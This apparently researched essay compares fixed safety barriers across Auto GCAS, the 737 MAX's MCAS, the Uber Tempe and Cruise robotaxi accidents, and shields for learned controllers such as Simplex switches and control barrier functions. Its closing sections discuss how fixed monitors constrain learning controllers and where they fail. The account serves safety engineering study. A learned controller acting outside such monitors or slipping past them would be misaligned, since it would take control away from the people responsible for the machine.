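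1. The software predicts the path of a recovery that starts now. The recovery consists of a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
2. The software scans the map ahead and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the terrain.
3. It adds a safety buffer to the terrain and checks whether the predicted recovery would touch it.
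4. If so, the autopilot takes the controls and flies the recovery.
5. The pilot gets the controls back as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

The important check is in the third step, where the software tests whether a recovery would still work. It intervenes just before recovery becomes impossible. A dive alone is no reason to intervene, because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose.

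The height at which this happens depends heavily on the dive. As a rough example, suppose an F-16 flies at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) over flat ground and needs one second to react and roll. About 4 g of the 5 g pull bends the flight path, so the aircraft follows a curve of radius *r* = *v*²/4*g*, or about 1,020 metres. In a dive at an angle *γ*, it loses *v* sin *γ* of height during the first second and *r*(1 − cos *γ*) during the pull.

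| Dive angle | Height at which a recovery would just scrape the ground | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 90 m | 160 m |
| 30° | 240 m | 390 m |
| 60° | 680 m | 940 m |

A fixed minimum height would work badly for these dives. If engineers set it at 680 metres to suit the steepest, the system would interrupt the shallowest about 11 seconds too early. Skoog therefore prefers to measure the margin in time. The height at which the barrier acts varies, but the barrier is still static because the manoeuvre, the buffers and the rule for acting are fixed before take-off.

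The system also keeps control until the aircraft is on a safe course. If it handed control back as soon as the recovery started to work, an aircraft with an unconscious pilot might drop back into the dive and recover repeatedly, like the robot vacuum that keeps returning to the edge of the stairs.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked three requirements. Auto GCAS must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions.

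Under the first requirement, the system may act only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. It monitors its own inputs and does nothing if a part it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system, which could otherwise cause the autopilot to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS also does not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air.

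The system does not act during landings, to avoid impeding the pilot. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system therefore has priority only when the pilot does not overrule it, for example because the pilot is unconscious.

This order makes the system act late. An earlier recovery would leave more room for errors in the map or the prediction, but it would also interrupt pilots who had the dive under control. The designers accepted less room for error because not impeding the pilot ranks higher.

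The order would make no sense as a strict ranking, because a system that never acted would meet the first two requirements perfectly. The designers needed a threshold for what counts as interference, so they used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

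A recovery that starts late must also be forceful. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires such a recovery to use the largest permitted command and to pass the ground exactly at the edge of the keep-out zone. In the 30-degree dive above, a gentler 3 g pull would need about 140 metres more height, so it would have to start 1.4 seconds earlier, which would use up nearly all of the 1.5 seconds.

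The ranking seems right to me only because of how pilots respond to false alarms.

 

One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where many unnecessary reopenings are acceptable because people can always take the stairs.

### Saves, false alarms and limits

According to Air Combat Command, the system's developers flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures before it entered service. If the fly-ups were independent, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail under the same conditions. Under Skoog's plan, crews began with at least 4 seconds to spare and reduced this in steps to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

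The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated these figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds three F-22s, another type of fighter, to the aircraft saved.

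The higher count amounts to about one F-16 saved a year. Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, though there is little doubt when an unconscious pilot is in a steep dive. The counts are weaker evidence of how often the system works, because they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents is an estimate of its potential. Neither organisation reports how many unnecessary fly-ups occurred alongside its saves, so it is hard to tell how well the 1.5-second criterion works in service. Edwards Air Force Base reports that developers have adjusted the predictions and buffers since 2010 to reduce unnecessary fly-ups.

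Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft needs a fast, encrypted data link between planes, which the Air Force Research Laboratory said was still missing. Many aircraft also lack ground protection. The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on two related types, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In October 2024, a Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Aviation Week noted that the Navy had not released its investigation, so it is unclear whether the system would have saved them.

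### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Auto GCAS guards against human error, but its logic does not depend on whether a person or software is flying. The US Air Force has similarly used fixed limits to constrain learned controllers on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly experimental software.

From December 2022 to September 2023, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, made 21 test flights with the X-62A, according to Defense One (2024). In September 2023, a learned controller flew it in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could each disconnect the software independently, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights.

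The aircraft also has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a "safety trip system". If the aircraft exceeds a fixed limit, the system disconnects the experimental software and a safety pilot takes over with the ordinary F-16 controls. Engineers did not need a new barrier for each new version of a controller, and the laboratory says that the trip system let them update a controller and fly it again within hours.

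In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more gradual barrier on the same aircraft. It enforced g-force limits, minimum and maximum altitudes, and a virtual fence. The software continually predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within these limits. As the margin shrinks, it blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until only the backup remains. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But a human flew all five flights, so they don't show how the barrier would work with a learned controller.

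The dogfights are encouraging, but they cannot show that the controllers are reliable. Even if nobody had intervened in any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. For airliners, Hobbs and colleagues put the standard for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. DARPA (2023) also reported that the first flights differed somewhat from the simulations used to train the controllers.

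The tests show that engineers can try a learned controller in a fast and dangerous machine without first proving the controller safe. Flying suits this approach because the aircraft measures its altitude, speed, position and g-force directly. The flights also took place over a test range, with trained pilots ready to take over.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic rule that overrode pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high, and Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s.

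MCAS had the same basic parts as a static safety barrier. The measured quantity was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it exceeded a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over 9 seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, and it could repeat this any number of times.

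The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. The aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely.

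On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

### Sensing, authority and the pilots' knowledge

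The table compares Auto GCAS with MCAS as it was at the time of the crashes. Both systems were fixed rules that could take control from a trained pilot.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks for faults | One angle-of-attack sensor, not compared with the other |
| Response to a detected fault | Does nothing | No check that would detect a wrong reading |
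| Authority | One recovery, which ends when the aircraft will clear the ground | Repeated nose-down movements with no limit on their number |
| How pilots could stop it | Interrupt the recovery or switch the system off | Pause it with the control-wheel switches, or switch off the stabiliser motor |
| Pilots' knowledge | Training, a cockpit display and a familiar manoeuvre | Not explained in the pilots' manual before the first crash |

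The pilots' knowledge mattered a great deal in the first crash, because the Lion Air crew had to work out what was wrong while several warnings sounded and the nose kept dropping. F-16 pilots, by contrast, learn about Auto GCAS in training, and it recovers the aircraft the way they would themselves. But the Ethiopian crew had been told what to do and still could not save the aircraft, so better manuals alone would not have been enough.

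MCAS's sensing and authority were probably more important. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and comparing the two readings would have revealed the fault in both accidents. Limiting MCAS to one activation would also have given the crews a much better chance, even with the faulty reading. MCAS violated the first requirement of Auto GCAS, to do no harm, because a single bad measurement could make a minor aid the main danger.

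A mistake by MCAS was also more dangerous because an unnecessary push soon after take-off takes the aircraft towards the ground, while an unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually takes it away. Auto GCAS also acts only when a crash is seconds away, unlike MCAS, which intervened in aircraft that were climbing normally.

Boeing repaired MCAS by adding more fixed rules, which did not require the software to learn or to understand the situation better. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

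Both systems can safely do nothing when their measurements are doubtful, because a pilot is normally there to fly the aircraft. A machine without a driver or pilot needs another safe response.

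## Two robotaxi accidents

A driverless car usually responds to trouble by stopping. Engineers call the intended stop a minimal risk condition, and the movement leading to it a fallback manoeuvre. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal risk condition" only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk may be far from minimal. Unlike a humanoid, a stopped car won't fall over, but it can block an ambulance or rest on top of a person.

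Fixed emergency rules contributed to two serious accidents with American self-driving cars. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, software kept an Uber test car from braking as it approached a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

### Tempe: from detection to impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at 72 kilometres per hour under the control of Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds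 before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour, and she died at the scene.

The software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted the paths of the rest from their earlier positions and a typical goal for their class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate such a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

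| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
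| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors therefore tracked the woman for more than five seconds, and a few successive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways into the car's path. But each time the software changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, parallel to the car.

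### The delay before braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

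If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The car therefore braked least when a collision was certain, even though braking hard would have made it less severe.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking, but a car that often brakes hard for no reason will probably be hit from behind more often.

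The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. If it had started braking then, within its own limits, it would have hit the woman at about 50 kilometres per hour instead of 63. The reduction is small because the limit on how quickly braking could build up meant the brakes needed more than a second to reach full strength. After the accident, Uber removed the delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a collision, and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. Over the same 22 metres, the new limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 kilometres per hour.

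Different braking limits could not have helped until 1.2 seconds before impact, because the software did not predict a collision that needed hard braking before then. Uber therefore also changed how the software makes predictions, so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and allows for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time.

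### The factory brake

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a safety barrier that could have acted without Uber's software. It detected pedestrians and cyclists with its own radar and camera, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The factory radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no priority rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake at once. The designers resolved the conflict by removing one of the two systems.

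Volvo later simulated the accident with the factory system on, in 20 versions that slightly varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. These results may be a little optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo has an interest in the outcome. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed the system was designed for. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a motorised dummy and a real XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

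After the accident, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. The factory braking system now stays active while Uber's software drives. Both problems had ordinary engineering solutions, which Uber could have looked for before testing the car on public roads.

### The operator as the last barrier

The software's braking was suppressed and the factory brake was off, so only the operator could prevent the collision. She was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

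The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to respond, enough to avoid the pedestrian. But the investigators also blame Uber for relying on a person to monitor a machine that rarely fails. People do this badly, and their attention drifts more as the machine gets better. This operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

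Uber also gave the operator little warning. The software sounded no alert when it began to suppress the brakes. It sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. Volvo's simulation suggests that the factory collision warning, which was also off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away. An operator who braked fully one second after that warning could have stopped in time, and one who took 1.5 seconds would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour.

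Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but Uber seldom reviewed the footage. When supervisors did review it, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. Uber dismissed half of them and retrained the rest, so it knew that some operators were not watching the road.

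The table sets out the choices for which the investigators recorded a reason.

| Uber's choice | Reason | Effect in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress braking for one second | Avoid violent reactions to false alarms | The car lost most of its remaining time |
| Brake hard only if it would prevent the collision | Avoid extreme manoeuvres and leave emergencies to the operator | The car barely slowed |
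| Switch off Volvo's emergency brake | Avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands | No separate system could stop the car |
| Use one operator instead of two | Run more test cars | Nobody noticed that the operator was looking down |

Each choice looks defensible if the other safeguards work. A one-second delay matters less if the operator is alert, and a distracted operator matters less if the emergency brake works. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time, so perhaps nobody was responsible for considering the four choices together.

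### San Francisco: a stop, then a pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way in the second lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at 35 kilometres per hour and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the kerb lane.

The technical facts come mainly from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's data with a law firm's report to reconstruct the sequence of events. The robotaxi had tracked the woman continuously as she crossed. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. She entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds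 before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided the second collision. The software sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 30 kilometres per hour.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
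| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

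### Why the fallback rule fired

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over.

The mistake happened partly because the woman was so close to the car that its body hid her from the lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances. The software had last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked because the space ahead was occupied, but it had no reliable record of what was there. The software also had the car's position wrong, which made the pull-over seem necessary even though the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Exponent's review, as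 reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The car had other evidence of the woman's position. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The wheel slip eventually stopped the car, though the rule treated the slip as a driving fault. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. Every component worked as designed, but a safety function can meet its specification in full and still fail to prevent an injury.

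The pull-over rule had a sensible purpose, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that blocked streets and emergency crews. But a car that moves when it should stay put after a collision may crush somebody, which is far worse than holding up traffic by staying put unnecessarily. The software waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again, far too short a time for a person to check. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving, once it had lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit.

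### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 7 November 2023 to update the collision detection. The company said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary in the October accident. The recall report does not explain how the new software determines whether the car should stay still or pull over after a collision. It describes a defect that could occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path, which is narrower than the problem of a car moving without having identified what it hit.

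NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, had also identified another crash report involving a pedestrian and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But Cruise cars had problems with excessive braking as well. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* followed an investigation that NHTSA had opened in December 2022, after three reports of vehicles rear-ending Cruise cars that had braked hard. Adjusting the software to avoid either encroaching on pedestrians or braking excessively can easily make the other error more common.

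California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, largely because of how the company had reported the accident. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the accident. Staff at the briefings did not mention it. They intended to let a video show it, but poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. Regulators need to know that a bad fallback rule was triggered before they can correct it.

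### When a whole fleet asks for help

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a version of the rule that Koopman recommends, though for a different situation. Its cars could send remote staff a request for confirmation in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

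Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, though they sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

This can happen quickly. Suppose that 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for confirmation one time in five, making 80 requests a minute. If 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute, so the backlog grows by 40 cars every minute. On an ordinary day, with perhaps one dark junction in the whole city, the same staff would get very few requests.

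Stopping and asking works well after a collision because collisions are rare and seldom involve many cars at once. A power cut affects the whole fleet at once, much as a power surge can disable both channels of a safety circuit. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the response depend on the wider situation, but a fixed rule could do the same: if the operator declares a power cut, treat dark lights as four-way stops without asking.

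### Crash rates

The two accidents are weak evidence of how dangerous robotaxis are on average. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million kilometres) with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These large differences make it hard to argue that fixed fallback rules make robotaxis unsafe overall. However, the researchers work for the company, and the comparison depends on how they estimated the human crash rate. It also covers too few miles to draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The figures are for Waymo, whose cars differ from Uber's early test cars and from Cruise's,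 and they do not count the disruption caused by cars that stop safely in the wrong place.

### Partners or thresholds

Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, uses the Tempe accident to argue for a different kind of safeguard. He regards the car and its operator as a team and attributes the death to a lack of interdependence between them. The software did not alert the operator to the uncertain object ahead, and it could not detect that she had stopped watching the road.

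According to Lawless, the machine in a good team would alert its human partner to any change in the situation that affected their work. It would also monitor the human and stop the car safely if she was inattentive. A one-way threshold does neither, so the operator may learn of a change only when the car acts or fails to act.

Lawless supports this with a theory based on entropy, his measure of the energy and uncertainty a team wastes. In his theory, only well-matched teams produce less entropy than their members would separately. He also proposes that uncertainty about a team's structure, multiplied by uncertainty about its performance, is roughly constant. But he does not measure the entropy of the Uber car or its operator, so the equations add nothing to the evidence about the accident, and the practical argument depends on the facts in the NTSB report.

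Those facts support him on one point, which is that a person relied on as the last barrier needs to know when the machine is in difficulty. The software had been changing its classification of the object for several seconds before it detected an emergency, and an alert at that stage could have made the operator look up in time. Uber would have needed to test how often such an alert sounded for harmless objects, since operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

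Much of what Lawless wants can also be done with thresholds. After the accident, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and notifies a supervisor. The system gives the machine information about the human, but it is still an ordinary static barrier. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, the operator would have had about three seconds before impact instead of one. According to the NTSB, a driver could still have avoided the collision by braking fully about two seconds before it. Uber could also have made the car slow down if the operator ignored the chime.

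The simpler explanation, that Uber set its thresholds badly, also has more direct evidence. Volvo's emergency brake requires no cooperation from the driver, and it prevented most of the simulated collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay. Those tests were run at up to 40 kilometres per hour with improved software, so the delay may have been more useful at the old speeds. But the result suggests that Uber had given up a lot of safety to prevent false alarms it could have prevented in other ways.

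Both accidents also involved faults that changing a threshold would not have corrected. In Tempe, the prediction that fed the braking rule was wrong for most of the 5.6 seconds, and in San Francisco the car misclassified the impact. A separate barrier with its own sensors might have helped in Tempe. In San Francisco, the car could have followed a cruder rule that did not depend on the classification: after any collision that might involve a person, stay still until somebody has checked.

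Cruise's remote staff would have been partners in Lawless's sense, since they could see and hear what the car's software had misinterpreted. But they connected only after the car had started moving, and the software did not need their consent to move. A fixed rule requiring that consent would have given them time to use what they saw. The Waymo power cut shows the limit of relying on such partners, because a company has to employ enough of them to handle requests from every car at once.

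## Learned controllers behind a fixed shield

A learned controller can produce unexpected commands, so engineers often put a shield between it and the motors to block or replace unsafe commands. Similarly, the fixed limits on the X-62A could disconnect the experimental software. A well-known argument from 2016 is that such hard-coded protection will not be enough once learning machines do more complicated jobs.

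### The helicopter and the power grid

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot helicopter that learns to fly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions earn or lose points. The learner has to explore by trying actions that do not look best at the moment, and a bad choice near the ground would destroy the helicopter. Programmers can prevent this with a hard-coded override. When the helicopter comes too close to the ground, the override replaces the learner's command and spins the propellers to gain height.

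Amodei and colleagues think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. They doubt it would work for a learner that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, because such a learner could fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each. They would prefer a general method of exploring safely. They think it would help even with the helicopter, because engineers would need less special-purpose code.

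The helicopter's rule is also harder to get right than it looks. As with Auto GCAS, no single height suits every descent, so the threshold must also depend on speed. If there is a branch overhead, the climb itself may cause a crash, and designers can easily overlook such a danger.

### Unlisted dangers, untested situations and later changes

The case against fixed limits for learning machines combines several claims, which have different consequences for a barrier.

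One problem is that designers cannot list every danger. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so saves time. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket. A speed limit near people does not need a list of causes, because it applies to whatever command the controller issues. But the limit does not prevent harm that arises through a quantity nobody limited. In another of their examples, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet, which it could do slowly and gently.

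A learner also gets into situations that nobody tested. Suppose an arm chooses an action ten times a second and explores by picking one at random 5 per cent of the time. It makes 1,800 random choices an hour. If one in a thousand is dangerous, it does something dangerous about twice an hour. Amodei and colleagues add that exploring according to a consistent plan could do more harm than choosing at random, because the learner carries a bad plan through.

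A shield handles untested situations better than a test programme does, because it only has to check the current command. But it loses this advantage if it depends on a trained network to detect hazards. Amodei and colleagues warn that learned components can give wrong outputs with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data. A safety check that relies on a vision system to detect whether the route is clear may then fail without warning.

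The remaining claim is that a learning robot's behaviour changes after somebody has approved it. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 required the robot, workplace and task to be in their final form for the risk assessment. But a worker changes the task after the assessment by teaching the robot a new one through demonstration. Checking the demonstration is not enough. In an earlier experiment that they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure were different.

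Eder and colleagues suggest doing part of the safety assessment while the robot is running. A monitor then has to check only what the robot actually does, rather than the huge number of things it could do.

Many learned controllers do not change while they work, only when somebody installs a new version. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish between updating an estimate of the scene, which happens all the time, and changing the model's parameters, which requires further training. They say that new parameters need validation before release. A separate fixed shield can stay in place from one version to the next, as on the X-62A, provided the new version does not bring a tool, load or task with dangers the shield does not measure.

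### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers had a partial answer long before today's learned controllers. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a machine has two controllers. The complex one does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. The simple one may do no more than bring the machine to a safe state, but engineers have proved that it does so reliably. A switch, also simple enough to verify, selects one of them in each control cycle:

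1. The switch reads the complex controller's command and predicts where it would take the machine by the next cycle.
2. It checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
3. If so, it passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine has a comfortable margin again.

Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the same idea for learners and calls it "trusted policy oversight": the learner may dive towards the ground as long as a trusted controller could still pull out. So the paper objects to writing a separate rule for every failure, but not to all fixed protection. A Simplex switch needs only one rule, which is to stay where recovery is possible.

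The proof covers the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network that changes every week. However, the simple controller must work from every state in which it might have to take over. That may only require braking on a mobile robot, but a walking humanoid has to sit or kneel from any posture, which is much harder.

A weak backup also restricts the complex controller. If the backup can brake a mobile robot at only 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre of clear space ahead, plus the distance it travels during the reaction time. Twice the braking would cut the 1 metre to half a metre. Better brakes may therefore raise the robot's productivity as much as better learning would.

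A sudden switch between controllers can jolt the machine, so Singletary (2022) blends the two in his Caltech doctoral thesis, *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*. He used backup controllers to keep racing drones inside a virtual fence and away from each other, and later helped test a similar system on the X-62A.

### From blocking commands to limiting them

If a robot has only a few possible actions, such as forward, left, right and stop, its shield can be a table of which actions are safe in each situation. Engineers work out the table in advance, and they have to look more than one step ahead. For example, driving onto a ramp does no harm in itself, but if the robot cannot stop on the ramp, the shield has to block the move at the top. The shield can either remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

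An arm moves continuously, so it needs a formula instead of a table. A common choice is a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the limit. Let *d* be the distance between the arm and a person, and *d*ₘᵢₙ the smallest distance the designers allow. The margin is then *h* = *d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ. The shield limits how fast this margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

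The constant *α* is set in advance and determines how boldly the arm may approach. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at a speed *v*, the margin shrinks at exactly *v*, and the condition becomes:

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ)

The table uses *α* = 2 per second, *d*ₘᵢₙ = 0.5 metres and an arm with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The last column gives the speed limit under a simple threshold, which allows full speed until the distance falls to 0.5 metres and then requires a stop.

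| Distance to the person | Limit from the barrier function | Limit from a bare threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m or more | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
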